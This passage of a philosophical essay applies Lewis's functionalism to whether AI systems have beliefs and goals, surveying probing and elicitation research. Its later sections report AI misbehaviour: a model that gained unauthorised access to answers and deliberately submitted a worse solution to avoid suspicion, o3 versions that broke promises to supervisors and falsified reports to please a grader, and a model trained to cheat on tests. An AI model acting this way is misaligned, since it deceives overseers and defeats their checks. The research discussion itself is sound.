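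Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the conditions for truth are just as easy to meet. Take any way of dividing questions into two groups, and let h be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for those in the other. Now let p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two values always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss vanish. Here are four probes applied to three questions:

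| What the probe tracks | "Are cats mammals?" Yes / No | "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" Yes / No | "Is grass green?" Yes / No | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The correct answer** | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 |
| **The incorrect answer** | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 |
| **Whether the question begins with "Is"** | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 |
| **Nothing** | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 |

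With three questions, eight patterns of answers have zero loss, and each further question doubles that number. Each clause connects a statement with its own negation, and none connects one question with another, so we can reverse the answer to any question without changing the others. Separate groups of Ann's states could change places for the same reason.

A second theorem extends this to probes whose values fall between 0 and 1, using a slightly corrected loss that treats high and low values alike. Replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ for any set of questions leaves this loss unchanged. So for any probe and any possible set of answers, some probe gives those answers with the same loss as the original.

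This resembles what remained of Newman's objection once "causes" had a fixed meaning, since general rules of inference did little to settle what inner states are about. But Farquhar and colleagues noted that their theorems prove only that the rival probes exist. A search limited to directions in a model's activations may be unable to express most of these probes, or may never find them.

### Banana and shed

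Farquhar and colleagues tested what the search finds using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and a collection of film reviews. They made two texts from each review, one adding a statement that its sentiment was positive and the other a statement that it was negative. They then added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. They ran the search from 50 random starting points.

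Without the extra words, the search did well at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. With them, its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and many of the 50 probes distinguished "Banana" reviews from "Shed" reviews with 100 per cent accuracy. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a probe could not have done this by responding to that word alone. It had to give one value to "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed", and the opposite value to the other two combinations. This miscellaneous grouping still lay along a direction in the activations of a trained model, so limiting the search to such directions does not exclude every unnatural candidate.

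Real data doesn't contain randomly inserted words like "banana", so Farquhar and colleagues also tried inserting a remark that someone called Alice thought the film review was positive or negative. The probes then tracked Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In a harder version, earlier examples showed that Alice always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies, and the model had to infer her answer for a new text. Nearly half the probes tracked Alice's answers on companies while doing well on other topics. The researchers cautioned that a probe might have detected something simpler than Alice's opinion. In the film experiment, for instance, it might only have registered whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurred twice.

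Burns had argued that few features of a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list the candidates and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expected many such features, because a system that predicts internet text benefits from tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent, so adding more consistency rules would not separate them from the model's own.

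### What learned features contribute

The search still does better than Newman's argument would suggest. Newman could use any set of pairs as a relation, even a bare list, but a probe has to use a weighted sum of activations. The researchers also score the probe on questions outside its training set, where a list of arbitrary answers would be useless. An accuracy of 71 per cent shows that truth, or something closely correlated with it, is often among the easiest features to find.

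The clause about negation seems to contribute little to the method's success. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term of the loss in turn and tested the results on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On five sets of questions where the full method scored between 87 and 100 per cent, the confidence term alone scored between 81 and 100, and the consistency term alone between 60 and 70. A probe can be confident only if its weighted sums are large, so the confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. It also steers the search away from directions that are consistent only because almost nothing varies along them. The method therefore finds truth mainly where truth is already one of the most prominent differences between the paired texts.

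If another feature is more prominent, the search finds that feature instead. One set of questions is about which of two options is the more likely cause or effect of an event. For example, if a host served dinner, were the guests more likely to go hungry or to be gracious? On these questions, the direction that best met Schouten and Bloem's version of the consistency requirement separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones and did no better than chance at finding the correct answer. The second-best direction was correct 70 per cent of the time. Both directions fit the clauses well, and the clauses do not favour the more accurate one.

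The search also departs from Lewis by leaving out causation. Its loss depends only on whether certain numbers fit a pattern, and a direction could fit that pattern without affecting anything the model did. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested for causes with interventions like those used in causal abstraction. They gave a model a premise and a hypothesis, moved its representation of the premise along a truth direction, and checked whether its representation of the hypothesis moved too. The results suggest that these directions help cause the conclusions a model draws from what it has read. Lewis's internal clauses describe this kind of causal link between states, and it is better evidence of belief than two values adding up to one. But the probes also responded to context that was irrelevant to whether the hypothesis was true.

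### Making the answers predict one another

Since the original clauses treat each question separately, an obvious addition is a clause that connects different questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced one in a method called internal coherence maximisation. It does not examine activations. It searches for a set of "true" and "false" labels with a high score on:

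U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To measure mutual predictability, the researchers hide one example's label, show the model all the other labelled examples, and record the log probability it gives to the hidden label. They do this for each example and add up the results. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts of the score. Checking every set of labels would take too long, so the program starts with a few random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and sometimes accepts a worse score to avoid getting stuck.

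The paper shows how much each part contributes with an example of four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on a programming test is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. There are 16 ways to label these claims true or false. A rule that opposite comparisons cannot get the same label leaves four. Mutual predictability favours the two that treat honesty and correct code alike. These two are exact opposites, and the model's grasp of the word "harmless" favours the one on which honesty and correct code are the harmless options. That last step depends on what the model learned from people's writing, so it is not strictly an internal clause.

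Wen and colleagues used the resulting labels to train models from the Llama 3 family. The percentages below are accuracies on new examples:

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Training on labels from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is this solution to a school maths problem correct?** | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| **Is this answer true, or a common misconception?** | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
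| **Which reply is more helpful and harmless?** | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (individual people's judgements) |

The new method beats contrast-consistent search by 10 to 28 percentage points, but not all of that gain comes from the new clause, because the new method also trains the model itself, while contrast-consistent search only fits a probe to it. Wen and colleagues attributed most of the method's success to mutual predictability. When they dropped the rule against contradictions, accuracy on misconceptions fell only moderately, but on the comparison of replies the search nearly always gave every example the same label, since identical labels are easy to predict.

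They also built a task that the method should fail. Exactly one poem in each pair mentioned the sun, and that poem always counted as the "better" one. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Mutual predictability therefore works rather like Lewis's presumption in favour of natural contents, in that it excludes contrived standards. But Lewis allowed strange behaviour to override the presumption. Somebody might really judge poems by whether they mention the sun, and a search based only on predictability could not detect this.

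### Which additions helped

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), a team that included one of Wen's co-authors, later tested the method's ingredients separately in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. They measured how far each ingredient closed the gap in performance between a model given no examples and one given many correctly labelled examples. Examples with random labels closed between 53 and 93 per cent of the gap, presumably by showing the model what kind of question it was answering. A simple procedure that fed the model's own predictions back to it as examples, and corrected any contradictions, closed between 83 and 100 per cent. This procedure had no explicit term for mutual predictability, although reusing predictions probably raises it anyway.

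Their work also casts doubt on the most impressive row of the table. For the questions about misconceptions, the rule against contradictions relied on the correct labels, because it required two answers to a question to receive the same label whenever both were true or both were false. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. Once London was labelled correctly, the rule would make the labels for Rome and Moscow correct too, even if the model had no information about them. In that experiment, a supposedly internal clause therefore depended on facts about the world. The team also had trouble reproducing the method with the published code. On the comparison of replies, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46 per cent.

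*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why such methods work. It defines coherence as the probability that a model gives to all its answers taken together. A highly probable set of answers has a short description in a code based on the model, so maximising coherence means choosing the set of answers that is simplest by the model's own measure. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity in an ordinary programming language cannot separate sensible goals from degenerate ones. A language model's measure is different because it comes from an enormous quantity of human writing, in which people seldom have degenerate goals. The paper therefore counts the whole process, including the model's original training, as only partly unsupervised.

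That measure of simplicity still favours prominent features. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested several methods on maths problems after adding a line in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2, probably because these features are less prominent to models. On statements by politicians and other public figures, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts, even when the prompt asked about the facts. The tests included the less compute-intensive procedure that reuses a model's predictions, but not internal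 coherence maximisation itself.

Removing the distractions beforehand has not solved the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which Hänni co-wrote, proposed sorting the activations into clusters and adjusting each cluster separately to remove prominent but irrelevant differences before the search. When Canavan and colleagues applied this method to the problems with the professor, accuracy did not appreciably improve. Combining the outputs of many probes helped in some cases but not others.

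### Clauses about the world

Adding more rules of logic could not guarantee that a search for beliefs picks out truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) lists several properties that are as coherent as truth, such as being true in some other possible world. In a world where Paris is in Italy, the true sentences obey every law of logic and probability, so even a search that enforced all those laws could pick out the sentences true in that world instead of those true in ours. Other examples include being true and easy to verify, and being believed by most Westerners.

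Herrmann and Levinstein therefore require more than coherence. A belief-like representation should be accurate on questions whose answers the model has had ample opportunity to learn, and it should work the same way across subjects. The model should use it to produce its output. They connect the accuracy requirement with Lewis's Principle of Charity, though Lewis also allowed for mistakes that a person's evidence would explain. They prefer truth alone as the standard because it is hard to say which mistakes someone should have picked up from reading most of the internet.

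Accuracy is not enough either. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences with known truth values, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and got high accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent on a set of common facts. The probes had matched the world on the training sentences but violated the simplest internal clause. This suggests that each kind of clause rules out candidates that the other allows.

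Hänni remarked that adding a few labelled examples, such as the truth of "2 + 2 = 4", would make the search depend on the facts as well as on coherence. Canavan and colleagues tried something similar. They trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They measured how often the probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing would give 0.5. When at least 99 per cent of the unlabelled examples available for training were safe, the probe reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, and no other method exceeded 0.75. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe reached only 0.67.

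A few labelled facts about numbers can therefore help more in finding a model's beliefs than many coherence requirements, at least if the model is large enough. But such labels tie a probe to what is true, and a model may believe something false. Farquhar and colleagues observed that there is no settled procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know. A probe that agrees with people on easy questions may also agree with them on hard questions where the model's beliefs differ, and we could detect this only by examining how the model uses the representation.

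## Whether current AI systems satisfy the platitudes

To fill the role that common sense gives to belief, a representation would have to not only track truth but also respond to evidence, lead to further beliefs, and combine with some goal to produce action. Whether an AI system contains such a representation depends on what kind of system it is.

A plain chat model takes in text, produces text and remembers nothing from earlier conversations. An agent is a program that runs a language model repeatedly, keeps notes for it and carries out the model's commands, such as searching the web or editing files. By 2026, such agents can work on one task for hours. Suppose a company's payroll program is paying some people twice. A chat model can suggest what might be wrong, while an agent can open the program, run it on last month's figures, find the faulty line, rewrite it and run the program again.

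### Going through the clauses

| | Plain chat model | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief, input** | Reading that something is so tends to change what it goes on to write | Test results, error messages and images also change what it does |
| **Belief, internal** | Draws many ordinary inferences, but unevenly | Does the same, and can check its conclusions |
| **Belief, output** | Tells the user which line is faulty | Rewrites the faulty line |
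| **Desire, input** | Requests set its aims; hunger, thirst and pain never do | Requests and obstacles both set its aims |
| **Desire, internal** | Works out means to an end within a reply | Takes on smaller aims and drops them once it has achieved them |
| **Desire, output** | Writes what would help | Tries one method after another until the program works |

Lewis's input clauses for belief, which mention elephants and open eyes, don't apply to a text-only model because it has no eyes. The nearest platitude that could apply is that people tend to believe what they read. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes good evidence for something similar. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board to it. Probes could identify what was on each of the 64 squares from the network's activity,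 with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers changed the activity representing a black tile to represent a white one, the network produced moves that suited a white tile. The network's internal state therefore has roughly the causes and effects of a belief about the board, although an interpreter could still say that it is about patterns in lists of moves.

Current models satisfy the input clauses for desire less well, since nothing makes a model thirsty. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) consider this a shallow difference, because someone who could never feel hunger would still be a person. Lewis would find that reply harder to use, because he could interpret such a person by what is normal for human beings, but no model of any kind gets hungry. He also defines mental terms together, so the theory that defines "belief" also defines "pain" and "thirst". A system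 without states that fill the roles of pain and thirst is at best a near-realisation of that theory. The simplest repair is to restrict the theory to perception, belief, desire and intention, which still leaves many platitudes.

The two systems differ most on the output clauses. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein thought that behaviour offered too little evidence of what a model believes. An experimenter can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by letting the person pick one and paying a dollar if it is true. A model cannot collect the dollar, and models at that time did no long-term planning, though agents now do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a case that the AI company Anthropic reported about its model Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, and it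 handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That action makes sense only given a belief about what a checker would think and a desire to avoid suspicion.

Current AI systems satisfy the internal clauses, which link mental states to one another, in some cases but not others. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which researchers altered a layer of the language model GPT-J so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as someone who believed it was there would. But it did not name the Eiffel Tower when prompted with "Rome has a tower called". GPT-J is small by present standards, and people also fail to draw obvious conclusions, so this failure is stronger evidence against a perfect fit with the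 platitudes than against a near one.

Three of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief in a model correspond fairly well to these clauses: accuracy to the input clauses, coherence to the internal ones, and use to the output ones. To illustrate use, they imagine telling a model that it is raining and asking whether to bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using that representation as a belief.

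Herrmann and Levinstein's remaining standard, uniformity across subjects, matches none of Lewis's platitudes. They cite some evidence against it from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction representing truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. This would not worry Lewis, because nobody knows whether a person's beliefs about cities and about numbers take the same form in the brain, so uniformity can hardly be a platitude. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, because uniformity makes beliefs easier for researchers to find.

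### Concepts without attitudes

Researchers have found many states inside models that respond to particular subjects. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input describes the bridge, mentions it in another language or shows a picture of it. Its strongest responses occur only when the bridge is present. When researchers amplified this state and someone asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, the model answered, "The Golden Gate Bridge itself."

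This state has distinctive causes and effects, but they are not those of a belief or a desire. Someone who believed that the bridge was in San Francisco, or wanted to visit it, would not offer it as food. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* stresses this difference. It matters a great deal whether a system believes that a war has started or has the goal of starting one, and we cannot tell which from a state that merely responds to war.

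He proposes that researchers aim for a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Lewis had suggested much the same format for Karl in 1974, with a degree, a time and a sentence for each belief or desire. Existing methods fall well short of this. Editing a fact deals with one proposition at a time, training a probe requires researchers to know which propositions are true, and neither method currently finds goals.

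A log would also need a theory of what gives a state its content. Chalmers thinks that no complete theory exists and that a good one will probably combine what causes a state with how the system uses it. But he expects that any AI system, however strange its psychology, will tend to do what it believes will bring about what it desires. This is the most important of the platitudes, and Chalmers thinks it is plausibly part of what it is to believe and desire, which is how Lewis views the platitudes in general.

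### Agents that keep their beliefs in a file

Some agents write down their beliefs and plans, which seems to make a thought log unnecessary. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) focuses on the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a text file called a memory stream, which starts with a description of its job, relationships and goals. The program adds a sentence for everything the inhabitant observes. A language model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day, which it can revise as things happen. One inhabitant began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan.

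Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that such an agent believes something when its memory stream contains a sentence saying so, and desires something when the stream contains a sentence beginning "You desire that". They apply Lewis's theory directly. The designers made these sentences work as the platitudes describe, so the theory seems to imply that the agents have beliefs and desires. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) adds that the sentences count as beliefs or desires because of the roles the agent's architecture gives them.

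This is the clearest case yet of engineers building something to fit the platitudes, but a sentence in the file affects what the agent does only through the language model that reads it. If the model ignored the line about the party, the line would not be a desire, even if its English wording described one. Chalmers makes a related point about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. He cites work by Turpin and colleagues which suggests that the written reasons often misstate why a model gave its answer. On Lewis's theory, a belief or desire is whichever state has the right effects, so when the notes conflict with the agent's behaviour, the notes are wrong about what it believes or wants.

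The proposal also implies that the sentence "You desire that the party goes well" is both the agent's desire and its belief that it has that desire, since the sentence is in the memory stream and satisfies the rules for both. The agent would then have the desire exactly when it believed it did, whereas people are often wrong about what they want. A better account would treat the sentence as a belief about the agent's aims and look for the desire in whatever makes the agent act on it, which may be partly in the file and partly in the model.

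### From answering questions to having goals

Cappelen and Dever think this investigation is unnecessary. They start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They argue that whoever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that whoever knows something believes it. They add that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent.

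The links resemble Lewis's platitudes, but Cappelen and Dever say they are not functionalists. They treat answering a question as strong evidence of belief, not as part of what belief is. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we reasonably conclude he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. Similarly, a case like Block's Bolivian economy shows at most that the evidence of a mind could mislead us.

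Cappelen and Dever start from people's ability to tell what has a mind. They consider it well over 99 per cent reliable, and point out that ELIZA, an early chatbot with canned replies, fooled people only briefly. But until recently only humans could hold a long conversation, so people may only be good at recognising humans. Cappelen and Dever raise this worry in a footnote, and reply that people readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. This does not fully answer the worry, because models learn from human writing to produce the same signs that people rely on.

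Lewis would have to infer that ChatGPT answers a question from the fact that certain strings of letters tend to follow certain others, because his output clauses must avoid mental words. The argument also leaves the goal underspecified, since it shows at most that the system aims to answer. A system could have that aim because it wants to inform the user, to please the user or to get a high score.

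In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) adopts Dennett's intentional stance because it is the approach most favourable to language models. When he asked ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac, it answered that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, and then correctly answered that he had not been in Rome that day. Crediting the system with beliefs helps to predict such answers, but even on this approach Frankish concludes that language models have few kinds of mental state and do only one kind of thing for a reason. He also follows Dennett in ascribing no richer content than prediction requires. If the aim of producing a suitable reply predicts everything a chat model writes, there is no need to add a desire to help. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* goes further and denies that models could plausibly have the intentions that meaningful speech requires.

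Goldstein and Levinstein take an intermediate position. They test models against existing theories of mind and find strong evidence that models represent the world, but they think the evidence is inconclusive on whether models have beliefs and desires in the full sense. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals, and find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. An agent that spends an afternoon repairing a payroll program adds to that evidence, because a single aim explains hundreds of different commands. A sceptic can still say that the agent is only producing the commands a competent engineer would.

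### Which system has the beliefs

That reply raises the question of who or what the beliefs and goals belong to. There are several candidates:

- **The weights:** the numbers that training produces, which every copy of the model shares
- **A running copy:** the weights at work on a particular computer
- **One conversation:** the activity that a single exchange produces, together with its text
- **The agent:** a running model with its notes and tools
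- **The character:** the helpful assistant, or whoever else the text portrays

Goldstein and Levinstein tend to treat the language model as having the representations and the chatbot built on it as having the dispositions to act. Frankish says the subject can't be the model as an abstract type, because abstract things cause nothing. He assumes that it is a physical copy of the model, but allows that there may be a case for counting each chat session as a separate subject.

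Lewis's definitions apply better to a running system than to a file of weights on a disk, because the file does not respond to evidence or act. They also give some support to counting believers by conversation. Suppose one user tells a model that the office is closed on Friday, and another tells the same running copy that it is open. Each conversation will proceed sensibly from what its own user said, and neither will affect the other. If the copy were a single believer, it would hold two contradictory beliefs that never interacted. It makes better sense to say that there are two believers that share many beliefs. This is consistent with Chalmers's distinction between standing and active attitudes. He suggests that a neural network's weights encode what the system believes even when the belief is idle, and its activations encode what it is judging at the moment. An agent that keeps notes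 across many sessions would be a longer-lived believer than any of the conversations it consists of.

The character is a harder case. A language model can write the words of a nurse or a murderer, and a sceptic may say that the helpful assistant is just another part it plays. The assistant would then have beliefs only in the sense that Hamlet does, and the roles that the platitudes describe would be filled only within a story.

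The objection that an AI system is only playing a character is more convincing for a chat model than for an agent. Hamlet's desire for revenge causes deaths only in the play, but an agent playing a careful engineer changes a real payroll. Some state of the system causes that change, and on Lewis's account a state that actually occupies the role of a desire is a desire, whatever character the system is playing.

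A possible test is to change the model's character and see which states keep their roles. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs would help a model that wanted to deceive as much as one that wanted to tell the truth. If the same internal state leads an honest character to name Paris as the capital of France and a lying character to avoid naming it, then that belief belongs to the model rather than to either character. Similarly, a goal that persisted across characters and tasks would be the model's own, while one that disappears when the character changes belongs only to the conversation in which it appeared.

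### Changing a belief to reveal a goal

Højmark and colleagues looked for a goal of that kind. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might acquire the goal of doing what its users or developers want, or the goal of doing whatever the grader rewards. The two goals produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

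The researchers separated them by changing what models believed. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of programming and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If f is a style, such as using double quotation marks, the measure is:

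gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and leadership does not) − (rate of f when leadership prefers f and the grader does not)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behaved, so that the model had no described behaviour to copy. The researchers trained the model on the documents because it might disbelieve such claims in a prompt or recognise a test.

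An earlier version of the method, which taught a model only one party's preference, failed because of the kind of problem Chisholm described. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law favoured a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Because one new belief had led to another, its behaviour did not show whom it wanted to please. The later version blocks that inference by teaching the model that the two parties have opposing preferences.

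The researchers tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader, perhaps because its training had not fully worked.

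They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from four points in a training run that included no safety training. Over 14 sets of programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or an invented European law. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little.

A further experiment put honesty at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. Different goals predict different results:

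| What the model might want | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| **To finish, whatever anyone prefers** | Breaks promise | Breaks promise |
| **To be honest, whatever anyone prefers** | Keeps promise | Keeps promise |
| **To do what the leadership wants** | Keeps promise | Breaks promise |
| **To do what the grader rewards** | Breaks promise | Keeps promise |
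| **Result for the late version of o3** | Broke it 87% of the time | Broke it 9% of the time |
| **Result for the early version of o3** | Broke it 40% of the time | Broke it 24% of the time |

The late version's results fit only the goal of doing what the grader rewards, at least as its main goal in this situation. The early version cared much less about the grader. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, showed the same difference.

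The honesty results also fit a perverse rival interpretation, that the model wanted to thwart the leadership. The programming tasks count against this, because such a model should have sided strongly with users whenever they disagreed with the leadership, and the late version did not.

Stalnaker's exchange of beliefs and desires is still possible. An interpreter could say that a model which has read that the grader rewards finishing comes to believe that the grader rewards honesty, and breaks its promise because it wants a low score. No choice the model makes could refute this interpretation. We can exclude it by combining the input clause that reading something tends to cause the belief that it is so with the model's answers when the researchers asked it directly about what it had read. The experiment can therefore identify a goal only because a platitude supplies the content of the belief.

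Each trained copy is also, strictly speaking, a new model, so the researchers had to assume that the documents changed nothing relevant except its beliefs. Some independent evidence suggests that the method measures something real. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to cheat on programming tests. For one style of programming, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the original model. For a similar version of another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15, and Redwood had already noticed that this version seemed to have learned less from the training.

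The experiments compared only a few parties, so some other standard, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence o3 more than the grader does. The experiments also do not show whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Another pair of beliefs might distinguish these two motives. A model that learned that high scores would lead its developers to change its goals should still seek high scores if it wanted approval for its own sake, but stop if it wanted to protect its goals.
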